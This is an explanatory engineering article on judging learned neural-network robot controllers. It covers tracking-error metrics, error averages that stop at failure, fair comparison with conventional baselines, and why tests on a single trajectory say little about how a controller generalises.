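# Validating neural network controllers for robots: what low tracking error shows and what it leaves untested

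## What a learned low-level controller is

A low-level controller is the part of a robot's software that issues motor, torque, thrust or joint commands at a high rate so that the robot follows a desired motion. Engineers have traditionally written these controllers as short formulas with a few tuned constants. In a learned low-level controller, a neural network does part or all of the controller's work. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets them. Researchers have used learned low-level controllers on drones, four-legged robots, humanoids and factory arms.

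The low-level controller is the bottom layer of a robot's control stack. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes three layers. The slowest handles language and goals. The middle layer turns camera images and other sensor data into joint targets 200 times a second. The lowest, "System 0", is a network of 10 million parameters that issues joint-level commands 1,000 times a second to carry out those targets while keeping the robot balanced. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. If the arm goes where the upper layers directed it but reaches for the wrong cup, the error is in those layers rather than in the low-level controller.

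### The control loop

The humanoid tracker in *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows each stage of the loop. It controls the Unitree G1, a robot with 29 driven joints. The loop begins with the reference, which is the desired motion over time. Here, the reference is a sequence of robot poses, 50 per second, adapted from recordings of people moving. At every step, the network receives the reference for the present moment and the next 0.16 seconds. It also receives measurements of the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's rate of turn, and the position and velocity of every joint. These measurements and the network's previous output make up 93 numbers per time step. The network receives five such sets from the last 0.16 seconds, which give it a short record of how the robot has been responding.

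From these inputs the policy, the field's word for a trained network that maps observations to commands, computes 29 target joint angles. A simple formula in the motor drivers then converts each target into a torque:

τ = Kp · (r − q) − Kd · v

Here r is the target angle, q the measured angle, v the joint's velocity, and Kp and Kd are fixed numbers called gains. In this proportional-derivative (PD) law, Kp multiplies the error, r − q, and Kd multiplies the error's rate of change. The law treats the target as momentarily still, so that rate is −v. Suppose Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian and Kd is 2 newton-metre-seconds per radian. A joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving toward it at 1 radian per second receives a torque of 10 − 2 = 8 newton-metres.

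The torque acts on the plant, which is the physical system under control, including its motors and delays. The robot moves, the sensors register the result, and 20 milliseconds later the policy computes a new set of targets. The tracking error is the difference between the reference and what the robot does at the same moment. Feedback is any part of the command that responds to this error, while feedforward is any part that comes from the upcoming reference before an error has appeared.

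The plant usually includes parts that an engineer cannot inspect. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that one or more further control layers lie between a policy and the motors, often in closed vendor firmware with hidden filters, rate limits and protective cut-offs. General-purpose simulators omit the lowest of these layers, so a command that worked in simulation can reach the real motor late or altered.

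### Three uses of a network

In the most ambitious use, the network is the whole controller, turning measurements and a reference into commands. On a humanoid, the commands are commonly joint targets for PD loops, as in Cao and colleagues' tracker and *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026). On a drone, they can be the motor commands themselves. Such a network can be small. The three-layer quadrotor policy in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) has 2,084 parameters, and Figure's System 0 has nearly 5,000 times as many.

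A network can also serve as a feedforward model in front of a conventional loop. Chen and Wen (2019), in *Industrial Robot Trajectory Tracking Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, worked with a six-jointed ABB factory arm whose built-in controller accepts a commanded angle for each joint every 4 milliseconds but gives users no access to the servo loop. The arm lags behind its commands and distorts them, so Chen and Wen placed one network per joint ahead of the servo loop to compensate. Each network, called an inverse-dynamics model, takes 0.1 seconds of past and 0.1 seconds of future desired path and computes an altered command that makes the arm move close to that path. In ABB's simulator, the networks reduced the first joint's largest error after the initial transient from 0.0391 to 0.0035 radians on a sinusoidal test motion.

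Chen and Wen's network never receives the measured angles, so it closes no feedback loop of its own. Chen and Wen argue that it therefore cannot destabilise the arm. For the same reason, it cannot react when something pushes the arm, so the servo loop still has to do that.

In the last use, a conventional controller is still the main controller and a network adds a correction to its output. *Residual MPC* (2025) writes this as π = π₀ + π_residual, the nominal controller plus the learned correction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Nobar, Rupenyan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a robot arm following an object on a conveyor. The conventional controller acted on the error and its accumulated sum. Adding the learned correction reduced the mean tracking error from 1.1–1.4 millimetres to 0.3–0.7 millimetres across the conveyor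 speeds tested.

A correction can also adapt while the robot is running. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone controller whose network is trained on 12 minutes of flight data and then stays fixed. Only a few coefficients that mix the network's outputs change in flight. An adapting controller is harder to characterize in a test because its response to a given error depends on what has happened since take-off.

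These differences affect how to interpret a reported error figure. A feedforward network works alongside a conventional loop that engineers can analyse separately. If the network is the whole controller, there may be nothing else to catch a bad command.

### Training and domain randomisation

Most networks that act as the whole controller come from reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulated robot tries out commands, a reward function scores what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total score:

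J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over simulated runs. For a tracking controller, the reward rises as the robot gets closer to the reference, and penalties discourage behavior such as making unwanted contacts or driving joints past their limits. Cao and colleagues ran 262,144 simulated robots in parallel on 64 graphics processors. Because J is an average, a severe failure that is rare in training may lower it very little. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can also score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, a skill that is useless or dangerous on a real machine.

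In imitation learning, an expert supplies the right command for each situation, and a student network learns to reproduce it. The expert is often itself a network. In one humanoid method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, a teacher trained in simulation with information that no real robot has, and a student then learned to match the teacher's behaviour using only observations available on the robot. The student inherits the teacher's range of experience, including any gaps.

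Regression fits a network to recorded pairs of inputs and outputs, and suits feedforward models and corrections. Chen and Wen refined the command for each of many paths over repeated trials until a simulated arm followed the path closely. They then trained the networks to predict the refined command from the desired path. The real arm deviated from the simulated one on fast motions, so they repeated the refinement on the physical arm for 20 paths and refitted only the networks' last layer.

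That departure is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot. The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated robot and its surroundings at random during training. In Cao and colleagues' set-up, each simulated robot has its own friction, centre of mass, torso and wrist masses, and joint calibration error. Each run starts from a different joint state, and the simulator pushes the robot every four to six seconds. To score well across these variants, a policy has to tolerate the differences, and engineers hope the real robot will behave like one more variant.

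Whether a controller trained in simulation works on the real robot depends on what the engineers thought to vary. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to build a better model of the actuators, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Varying mass and friction widely does not correct a motor model that has the wrong form.

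### What "black box" means here

Although people often call these networks black boxes, anyone with the file can read every weight, and 2,084 numbers fill a few printed pages. But we have no short description that would let a person predict the command in a state nobody has tried.

A PD law has such a description. With Kp fixed at 100, doubling the position error doubles the proportional torque in every state, until the motor reaches its limit. The G1 has 29 joints with two gains each, so its PD law needs only 58 gains.

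The contrast is exact for a common type of network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input when it is positive and otherwise output zero. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) studies policies of this type. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the command follows a linear law, W·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, W a table of gains and b a constant offset. When the input crosses into another region, a unit switches on or off and the gains change.

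A toy controller with three units shows why this matters for testing. Let the command be

u = 10 · max(0, e) − 10 · max(0, −e) + 30 · max(0, e − 0.5)

where e is the error. As long as e stays below 0.5, this is an ordinary proportional law with a gain of 10. Above 0.5 the gain jumps to 40, and at e = 1 the command is 25 where the simple law would have given 10. Test runs in which the error never exceeds 0.5 cannot reveal this, however many there are, because the third unit outputs zero in all of them.

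The jump is easy to see in the formula for a three-unit network, but Cao and colleagues' basic tracker is much larger. It has 785 inputs and 29 outputs, so even a single linear law with the same inputs and outputs would contain 22,765 gains, and a ReLU network can have a different set of gains in every region. Training also doesn't seem to leave a visible border around the states it covered. In simulated locomotion, Cohan and colleagues found that the regions were about equally dense along the trained policy's own path and along paths produced by random actions. Counting regions would therefore give a reviewer little help in identifying which states the policy had practised.

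The contrast with conventional control has limits. Engineers also design control laws whose gains change from region to region, a practice called gain scheduling, but they choose the boundaries and can list the gains. And although an engineer can predict the command from a readable law, the robot's motion also depends on the plant, so a PD controller with well-understood gains can still shake a flexible arm or tip over an overloaded robot.

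### What the controller may have to generalise over

Here, a controller generalises if it behaves acceptably in conditions that played no part in its training or tuning. For a tracking controller, the new conditions can differ from the old ones in the reference, the starting state, the plant, or the disturbances acting on the plant.

A new reference may be faster, or turn more sharply, than any in training. Chen and Wen trained their network on smooth paths. On a noisy random path it still helped, but less, even though the simulated arm was the same. A new starting state puts the robot off its reference from the start, perhaps tilted or already moving. A changed plant may have a heavier load, worn gears, or a run-down battery that lowers the torque the motors can deliver. A disturbance, such as a gust or a push, comes from outside the robot and can occur at any point in the run.

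This division has a formal counterpart in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes each run by a context, a set of parameters that stays fixed until the run ends. The context can change the reward, and with it the goal, as well as the distribution of starting states and the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and command. It can also change how the sensors report the state, which for a physical robot is convenient to treat as part of the plant. In these terms, domain randomisation widens the set of training contexts in the hope that the real context will lie inside or near that set.

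Kirk and colleagues also argue that "better generalisation" means little until someone specifies the contexts, because a change that improves performance in some contexts can worsen it in others. A controller that handles a dozen new paths may still fail with a new payload. The usual measure of generalisation is the drop in average score from training to test contexts, which can mislead because a policy that performs equally badly in both shows no drop.

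Published evidence often covers only a small part of this space: one path, a start on or near it, a robot in its usual condition and still air. The path may not even be new to the controller. Cao and colleagues warn that benchmark motions may overlap with the public recordings used to train trackers, and they kept every motion in their evaluation out of their own training data. When a report cites low error in a few such runs as grounds for trusting the controller, it relies on the inference that the error will also be small in other runs.

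## Judging whether a tracking error is low

A figure such as "4.5 cm tracking error" summarizes thousands of measurements, and two standard ways of summarizing the same run can give results that differ by more than a factor of ten. A reviewer therefore needs to know which measure the engineers used and how much error the task allows. Even an error within that limit doesn't justify using a learned controller if a conventional one would have done as well.

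### Measures of tracking error

At sample k, let rₖ be the reference position and pₖ the robot's measured position at the same moment. The error eₖ = ‖rₖ − pₖ‖ is the distance between them. For a run of N samples, the usual measures are:

- mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N
- RMSE (root-mean-square error) = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N)
- peak error = max(e₁, …, e_N)
- 99th-percentile error = the smallest value that at least 99% of the samples do not exceed
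- steady-state error = the mean of eₖ over the late part of the run, once the effects of the start have died away
- settling time = the earliest time t such that the error stays within a chosen band from t until the end of the run

The band used to define settling time is a convention. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses 2% to describe how quickly a drone's motors respond to a sudden change in command.

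Squaring gives large errors more weight in the RMSE than in the mean, but not enough to make them visible. Suppose a robot stays 2 cm from its reference for 99% of a run and is 40 cm away for the remaining 1%. Then

RMSE = √(0.99 × 2² + 0.01 × 40²) = √19.96 ≈ 4.5 cm

A second robot that stays 4.5 cm off the path throughout has the same RMSE. If there is an obstacle 10 cm from the path, on the side to which the robots stray, only the first robot hits it. Yet the first robot has the lower mean error, 2.4 cm against 4.5 cm, and its 99th-percentile error is only 2 cm because the excursion makes up exactly 1% of the samples. Of the measures that cover the whole run, only the peak error, at 40 cm, reveals the collision.

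The RMSE only weakly limits how often large errors occur. If the error is at least E for a fraction f of the run, those samples contribute at least f·E² to the mean square, so f can be at most (RMSE/E)². With an RMSE of 4.5 cm, the error could therefore equal or exceed the obstacle's distance of 10 cm for about a fifth of the run.

A single bad reading from the measuring system can determine the peak error. Reporting a high percentile of the error and the duration of the worst excursion alongside the peak helps to distinguish a measurement fault from a real deviation.

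On a robot with many joints, the engineer also has to choose what to measure. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports both a global error, which is the average distance between selected body parts and their reference positions, and a root-relative error, which is calculated after removing the horizontal offset and heading difference of the body as a whole. A humanoid that copies every gesture while drifting across the room has a low root-relative error but a high global error.

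*HIGenNTO* (2026) reports simulated trials in which a humanoid picks up a box and puts it down. SONIC, a general-purpose motion tracker, had a mean joint-angle error of 0.114 radians, compared with 0.182 for a tracker trained for such tasks. But with SONIC, the robot's body was on average 46 cm from its reference position, and the robot completed the task in only 8% of trials. With the other tracker, the figures were 7.6 cm and 99.5%.

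### Deriving a pass limit from the task

The pass limit for tracking error should come from the clearance the task allows. Suppose a drone that measures 15 cm from its centre to its propeller tips has to fly through the middle of a 60 cm gap. It has 30 − 15 = 15 cm of clearance on each side. The gap may be up to 3 cm from its position on the map, and the measuring system may misplace the drone by up to 1 cm. If the engineer reserves another 3 cm for conditions missing from the test, the limit on the peak sideways error is 15 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 8 cm.

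Tracking error compares the drone's actual and planned positions at the same moment, so it includes lateness as well as sideways distance from the path. A drone that flies exactly along the path at 2 m/s but 0.1 seconds late has a tracking error of 20 cm, even though it never leaves the path. For a fixed obstacle, the relevant distance is from the drone to the nearest point of the path. Lateness matters when the obstacle moves or another machine is waiting for the drone.

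Published benchmarks usually set much looser thresholds than this, because they are meant to detect when a robot has stopped following the motion altogether. *Ada-BFM* (2026) counts a humanoid motion as tracked if the error, averaged over body parts, never exceeds 0.5 m, so one hand could be further off. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* applies the same 0.5 m limit to each selected part separately.

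*How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) is a simulation study of drone controllers. It ended a run only if the drone was more than 10 m from its reference or tilted by more than 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees), and it warns that these are not operational safety limits. A controller could have a 100% success rate under such a rule and still cause many collisions.

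The engineer must also compare the error with that of the measuring system. If the measurement error is random, averages to zero and is unrelated to the robot's own error, the squares add:

(measured RMSE)² ≈ (true RMSE)² + s²

where s is the RMSE of the measuring system. With s = 1 cm, a measured 4.5 cm corresponds to a true 4.4 cm, and the correction hardly matters. A measured 1.2 cm corresponds to about 0.7 cm, and most of the mean square comes from the cameras.

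Timing errors can be larger. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, under motion-capture cameras that recorded 100 positions per second. On their fastest figure-eight, which reaches 2.5 m/s, the mean error was 5.1 cm. At that speed the drone travels 2.5 cm between samples, so misaligning the recording and the reference by one sample could shift the error by up to half the reported value. The error also covers only horizontal position, so the drone could sag by 10 cm without changing it.

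Some errors do not appear in the log. If the controller and the evaluation use the same position estimate, and that estimate is off by 5 cm, a good controller will make the estimate match the reference but leave the robot 5 cm away from it. The logged error will be near zero. Detecting this offset requires a position measurement that the controller does not use.

### Averaging only until the robot falls

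An evaluator usually stops the run when a robot falls or loses the motion. If the average error then covers only the samples before the stop, a controller can get a lower average by failing early. Suppose two controllers track a motion with five seconds of walking followed by five seconds of jumping, and both are 3 cm off during the walking. One gets through the jumps with an error of 6 cm, so its average is 4.5 cm. The other falls at the first jump, so its average covers only the walking and is 3 cm.

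A tracking error can be low because it leaves out what happens after a run fails. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a large humanoid benchmark, tested several trackers in simulation on reference motions recorded from professional performers. A run fails when the pelvis, a wrist or an ankle is more than 25 cm from its reference height, or when the pelvis is rotated by more than 1 radian from its reference. The joint error covers only the part of the run before the failure. On jumps, kicks and fast dance steps, TWIST2 had a slightly lower error than SONIC (0.112 versus 0.118 radians), but it completed 39.9% of the motions and SONIC completed 82.1%.

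Many papers measure tracking error only up to the point of failure. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) computes errors over the frames in which the policy is still "alive", and *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) uses Liu and colleagues' evaluator, which stops scoring at the first failure. Some papers drop failed runs entirely. *SONIC-K1* (2026) averages the error over successful clips, which excludes the motions that were too hard for the controller. Chen and colleagues mostly mark a failed test with an infinity sign, so readers can see the failure. But when one rival controller failed several of its ten attempts on zigzag paths, they reported a mean error of 11.4 cm from the successful flights, with a footnote.

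*HIGenNTO* avoids the problem by playing every reference to its last frame, even after a fall. However, the error of a fallen robot depends on where the reference goes next, so the average is partly a penalty for falling. *MimicAll* (2026) separately reports the fraction of each motion that the robot tracked and whether it stayed upright for the full run. Dao and colleagues report completion before accuracy, and they compare two settings of a controller using only the runs that both completed. Restricting the comparison to these shared runs is the easiest method to apply to existing logs, as long as the completion rates are reported alongside the errors.

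### Saturated and oscillating motor commands

Two controllers can follow a path equally well while sending very different commands to the motors. A motor command saturates when it reaches the most the motor can deliver. The tracking error may still be small then, but the controller cannot apply more force in that direction.

Dao and colleagues' simulations include a drone whose maximum thrust is only 1.097 times its weight, so hovering takes 95% of its top rotor speed. They tested eight variants of model predictive control (MPC), a method that repeatedly plans the next commands by optimisation. With the weakened motors, all eight completed a smooth 4-second move. When the reference instead jumped straight to the same end point, only one completed the run, compared with four at full thrust. These were single runs of a deliberately harsh test, but engineers could not have foreseen the difference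 from the completed smooth moves without also logging how close each motor came to its limit.

Oscillation is the other thing to look for in the commands. Simple measures exist, such as the mean change between successive commands:

mean command change = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + … + |u_N − u_{N−1}|) / N

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses this measure with a frequency-based one, which is more sensitive to small, fast vibrations. Dao and colleagues instead square the rate of change and sum it over the run. They compute it from the thrust and torques that the simulated motors produce, since limits and lag can make these differ from what the controller requested.

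By that measure, controllers with similar errors differed by a factor of nearly 3,000. Before tuning, a PID controller (a PD law with a third term for accumulated error) had an RMSE of 0.372 m and an input variation of 0.14 per second. MPC had an RMSE of 0.396 m and an input variation of 401 per second. Most of MPC's variation came from a minority of runs in which the optimiser failed and a backup controller took over. In a repeat with new runs, the tuned MPC had a median variation of 1.7 and a mean of 194, so an average can mislead about commands as well as errors.

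Learned controllers especially need this check because reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid command changes to raise the reward (*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, 2026). In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing the smoothness penalties from a humanoid's training raised its tracking success rate, but it also raised the high-frequency ratio of the commands from 0.009 in the baseline to 0.063. On a physical robot, such commands can cause mechanical shocks and faster wear (*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*, 2025).

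Chen and colleagues compared remedies on a real Crazyflie drone. Penalising the change between successive commands during training gave a mean tracking error of 1.6, 2.8 and 5.1 cm at three speeds. When they instead smoothed the network's output with a filter, the drone failed at all three speeds.

Conventional controllers oscillate too. When a Crazyflie drone followed a figure-eight, its mean error was 0.19 m with Molchanov and colleagues' network and 0.20 m with a hand-designed controller without its integral terms. In a hover test, the highest prominent frequency in the drone's tilt was 0.9 Hz with the network and 6.2 Hz with the hand-designed controller. The network did better here in its commands and the resulting motion, which the tracking errors alone would not have shown.

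### Low compared with what?

Papers on learned controllers often claim that the network tracks better than a conventional controller. Such a claim depends on which conventional controller is used as the baseline. In Molchanov and colleagues' comparison, the network's error was 0.19 m, slightly lower than the 0.20 m of a hand-designed controller without its integral terms. With those terms restored, the hand-designed controller's error fell to 0.11 m.

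Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined how drone researchers choose baselines. The conventional method in their study is geometric control, which consists of two nested PD loops. The outer loop computes the acceleration the drone needs:

a = Kp · (r − p) + Kv · (ṙ − v) + r̈ + g

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, and ṙ and r̈ are the velocity and acceleration of the reference. The term g is the upward acceleration that cancels gravity. The inner loop tilts the drone so that its thrust points along a. The learned controller is a network with three layers of 256 units, trained with reinforcement learning for 200 million simulated steps.

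Kunapuli and colleagues identified three asymmetries in earlier comparisons, all of which tend to favour the network.

First, the two controllers may be tuned to different objectives. Training maximises an explicit score, while engineers often tune a geometric controller by hand until it seems good enough. Kunapuli and colleagues used the same score for both, which awards up to 15 points for being close to the reference position and subtracts penalties for errors in heading, velocity and rate of turn. They used an automatic search to choose the geometric controller's eight gains to maximise that score.

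The second is the tuning data. Networks are often trained on the kind of path used in the test, while the baseline keeps gains chosen for hovering. In the new study, both controllers were tuned on the same family of smooth looping paths, called Lissajous curves, with the same range of starting errors.

The third difference between the controllers is feedforward. Many learned controllers receive a list of future waypoints, while the baseline lacks the reference acceleration term, r̈, or the corresponding terms in the inner loop. Without r̈, the drone can accelerate only after it has fallen behind. If the reference accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² and the position gain Kp is 10 s⁻², the drone settles 2/10 = 0.2 m behind it. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the next ten waypoints, from which the geometric controller estimates the derivatives it needs.

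They then ran each controller 1,000 times per task in simulation, on an ordinary quadrotor and on one with a rigid arm, whose tip had to follow the path. For the drone with the arm, the mean position RMSE on the looping paths shows what each asymmetry is worth:

| Set-up | Learned (m) | Geometric (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same paths, feedforward | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| Gains tuned by hand | – | 0.167 |
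| Trained or tuned on hovering only | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| No feedforward | 0.406 | 0.318 |
| Integral term in place of feedforward | – | 0.350 |

Feedforward has by far the largest effect on tracking error. The geometric controller's error is 2.7 times the learned controller's when only the learned controller has feedforward, and 1.2 times when both have it. When neither has it, the geometric controller has the lower error.

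On the ordinary quadrotor, with all three asymmetries corrected, the learned controller had a position RMSE of 0.119 m and the geometric controller 0.158 m. Plots of the error over time show that the learned controller closes the initial gap faster but then keeps a small steady-state offset, while the geometric controller's error converges to zero.

Both facts can be true because RMSE combines the two phases, in proportions that depend on the starting offset and the length of the run. Suppose one controller is 50 cm off for half a second and 4 cm off from then on, while another is 50 cm off for a full second and then exactly on the path. Over 5 seconds, the first has the lower RMSE, at 16.3 cm against 22.4 cm. Over two minutes, the second has the lower RMSE, at 4.6 cm against 5.1 cm. Kunapuli and colleagues' runs began up to 0.5 m from the reference along each axis, so the 0.119 m error largely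 reflects recovery from the starting offset and should not be read as the accuracy of a drone already on its path.

The training reward may help explain the learned controller's offset. The position reward falls with distance from the target, e, as exp(−e/δ), where δ is a tolerance. With δ at 0.8 m, a constant error of 2 cm lowers the reward by only 2.5%, so removing that error improves the reward very little. Kunapuli and colleagues reduced δ in steps to 0.1 m, where the same error lowers the reward by 18%, and found this essential for avoiding a large steady-state error.

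The plots show the median run, but a minority of the geometric controller's runs on the quadrotor must have gone much worse, because the standard deviation of its RMSE (0.20 m) is larger than the mean and errors cannot be negative. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control scores better, but their averages support this only for the drone with the arm (13.8 against 13.6 points). On the ordinary quadrotor, the learned controller scored higher (14.2 against 13.4).

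In some tasks, a fast response matters more than a zero offset. In one test, the drone with the arm had to catch a thrown ball, and the researchers varied how much time it had. One learned controller observed the tip of the arm, while another observed only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

| Time to catch | 0.79 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 s | 1.99 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, observing the arm tip | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
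| Learned, observing the centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| Geometric | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

With two seconds available, the controllers catch about the same number of balls. With less time, both learned versions catch far more than the geometric controller, so what it observes does not fully explain its deficit. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that its nested structure limits very agile motion. For a drone that inspects a wall slowly, the same evidence would favour the geometric controller.

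The whole study, including further tests with altered dynamics, took place in simulation, which the authors name as a main limitation. Some real flights show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues compared their network with a carefully tuned MPC controller on their own larger drone. MPC was more accurate on a slow figure-eight, with a mean error of 1.1 cm against the network's 1.4 cm, but less accurate on a fast one, with 11.7 cm against 7.7 cm. They caution that their comparisons may not be entirely fair because the controllers differ in their models, inputs and outputs.

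Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between conventional controllers. Dao and colleagues first ran four of them with fixed settings, and a sliding-mode controller, which switches its correction according to the sign of the error, came last with an RMSE of 1.105 m. When each controller was tuned with the same budget of 12 candidate settings, the sliding-mode controller came first with 0.115 m. On new runs, however, its lead depended on a wider search range for one of its gains; with the range the others had, it was level with PID, at 0.228 m against 0.231 m. Access to the future reference also reduced MPC's error on the smooth move from 0.169 m to 0.003 m.

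A baseline can also have an unfair advantage. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a simulated underwater robot followed a pipeline with an RMSE of 0.142 m under the best learned controller and 0.146 m under a model-based baseline. The baseline used the simulator's exact equations of motion, which nobody has for a real vehicle in water.

### A procedure for a fair baseline

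These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Before any tuning, fix the reference paths, starting states, run length, pass limit and score. Changing the run length afterwards can reverse the ranking.
2. Choose a conventional controller that specialists would use for this robot and task, with all its usual terms. A default controller from the drone's firmware, with gains for hovering, is a weak opponent.
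3. Give both controllers the same measurements, the same view of the future reference, the same update rate and the same motor limits. If one has an exact model of the robot, say so.
4. Tune the baseline automatically, on the score and the kind of paths that the network trained on. Equal effort has no exact meaning when one side has eight gains and the other hundreds of thousands of weights. A workable rule is to widen the search until further candidates stop helping. In Dao and colleagues' study, going from 12 candidates to 48 changed the errors by less than 2 cm.
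5. Freeze both controllers and run them on new paths from the same family, each path and starting state once with each controller. The number of runs has to be large enough to separate them.
6. Report completed runs first. For the runs that both completed, give the peak and a high percentile next to the RMSE, and separate the settling time from the steady-state error. Add the time each motor spent at its limit and a measure of command variation.
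7. Repeat the comparison with feedforward removed from both controllers. If the network's advantage disappears, much of it came from knowing the path in advance.

If the network and the conventional controller both stay within the pass limit, a difference of a centimetre or two in RMSE is a poor reason to choose the network, because the conventional controller is easier to analyse. Replacing it is justified only if the network can do something it cannot, such as catching the ball in one second.

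## What a test on one trajectory leaves unknown

A controller that follows one path accurately has issued good commands in the states along that path. To generalise, it must also issue good commands in the rest of its operating range, and one run visits very little of that range. A drone's motion has twelve basic state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. Dividing the range of each variable into low, middle and high gives 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. A one-minute flight recorded 100 times a second contains 6,000 samples, so it can cover at most 1.1% of these combinations. A smooth path covers far fewer, because successive samples mostly fall into the same combination.

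The count overstates the problem somewhat, because a drone never needs to enter most of these combinations and a network often behaves similarly in neighbouring states. The more serious gap is that the test gives little evidence of how the controller would respond to a large error. A controller that tracks well keeps the robot close to the reference, so its log contains few large errors.

### Three controllers with the same score

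A one-dimensional example makes this gap exact. Let x be the position, in metres, of a plant that drifts away from zero unless a command u holds it back:

dx/dt = x + u

The plant has to follow a reference r. Here the error keeps its sign, e = x − r, and the controller computes

u = dr/dt − r − k·e

The terms dr/dt − r are feedforward. They are the command that keeps the plant on the path if it is already there. The term −k·e is feedback with gain k. Substituting the command into the plant gives

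de/dt = x + (dr/dt − r − k·e) − dr/dt = (x − r) − k·e = (1 − k)·e

While k stays constant, the error at time t is therefore e(0)·exp((1 − k)t). It shrinks if k is above 1 and grows if k is below 1. Now compare three controllers that differ only in k:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain k | 3 | 0 | 3 while the error is under 5 cm, 0 beyond |
| Error after a start exactly on the path, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
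| Error 7 s after a 1 mm offset | under 0.001 mm | 1.1 m | under 0.001 mm |
| Error 2.8 s after a 6 cm push | 0.2 mm | about 1 m | about 1 m |

If the plant starts exactly on the path and nothing disturbs it, the error stays zero whatever the gain. All three controllers then send identical commands and have an RMSE and a peak error of zero. A simulator with exact starting states and no noise creates these conditions, so no number of different references would distinguish the controllers in it.

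Controller B is pure feedforward because its command depends only on the reference. Engineers sometimes produce such commands on purpose by refining them over repeated trials of one motion, as with the ABB arm. Chen and Wen (2020), in *Adaptive Neural Trajectory Tracking Control for Flexible-Joint Robots with Online Learning*, call this iterative learning control and point out that what it learns for one trajectory does not transfer to new ones. If a plant drifts away by itself and has no servo loop underneath, playing back stored commands has the same result as using B.

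### Noise on real hardware

A hardware test always includes some deviations, because no physical robot starts exactly on its reference or runs without disturbances such as sensor noise, moving air and sticking joints. Those deviations would make controller B fail its first real run, since a 1 mm offset grows to 1.1 m in 7 seconds. This is a good reason to value one flight above any number of noise-free simulations.

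The faster the error grows, the sooner noise exposes an instability. With a constant gain of 0.9, the error follows de/dt = 0.1·e. A 1 mm offset grows to only 7 mm in 20 seconds and takes 39 seconds to reach 5 cm. A 20-second flight would look excellent even though the controller is unstable.

Ordinary noise also fails to separate A from C, however long the run. Let d be a disturbance that pushes the plant at some speed, so that

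de/dt = (1 − k)·e + d

Suppose d never exceeds 4 cm per second in either direction. Controller A then keeps the error within 2 cm, because at 2 cm it moves the plant back at 2 × 2 = 4 cm per second. Controller C sends the same commands as A whenever the error is below 5 cm. Under the same disturbances, the two controllers therefore produce identical logs, and no statistic computed from those logs can distinguish the controllers.

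A 6 cm push distinguishes A from C. Under A, the error falls to 0.2 mm within 2.8 seconds. Under C, the correction is missing, so the error grows as 6 cm × exp(t) and passes 1 m after ln(100/6) ≈ 2.8 seconds. An engineer with the network's weights could also compute the gain at 6 cm directly, but the tracking log does not contain that gain.

A ReLU network cannot switch its correction off at a single point, as C does, but it can reduce the correction to zero over a narrow band of errors. Motor limits produce a similar effect even in controllers that are not black boxes. Suppose the motors cap A's correction, 3e, at 15 cm per second, which it reaches at an error of 5 cm. From 6 cm the plant still recovers, because the correction exceeds the outward drift of 6 cm per second. From 16 cm the drift exceeds the correction, and the error grows. A run with errors under 2 cm stays well below both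 the 5 cm error at which the correction reaches its cap and the 15 cm error beyond which the plant cannot recover.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal every parameter they want to determine. The idea dates from work in the 1970s on adaptive control and on system identification, which means fitting a model of a plant to recorded data. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give the formal definition. A signal w, which may be a list of several numbers, is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

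∫ w(τ)·w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the signal must move in every direction, with at least a minimum amount of energy, within every window of length T. If it never moves in some direction, a parameter that acts only in that direction can have any value without affecting the data.

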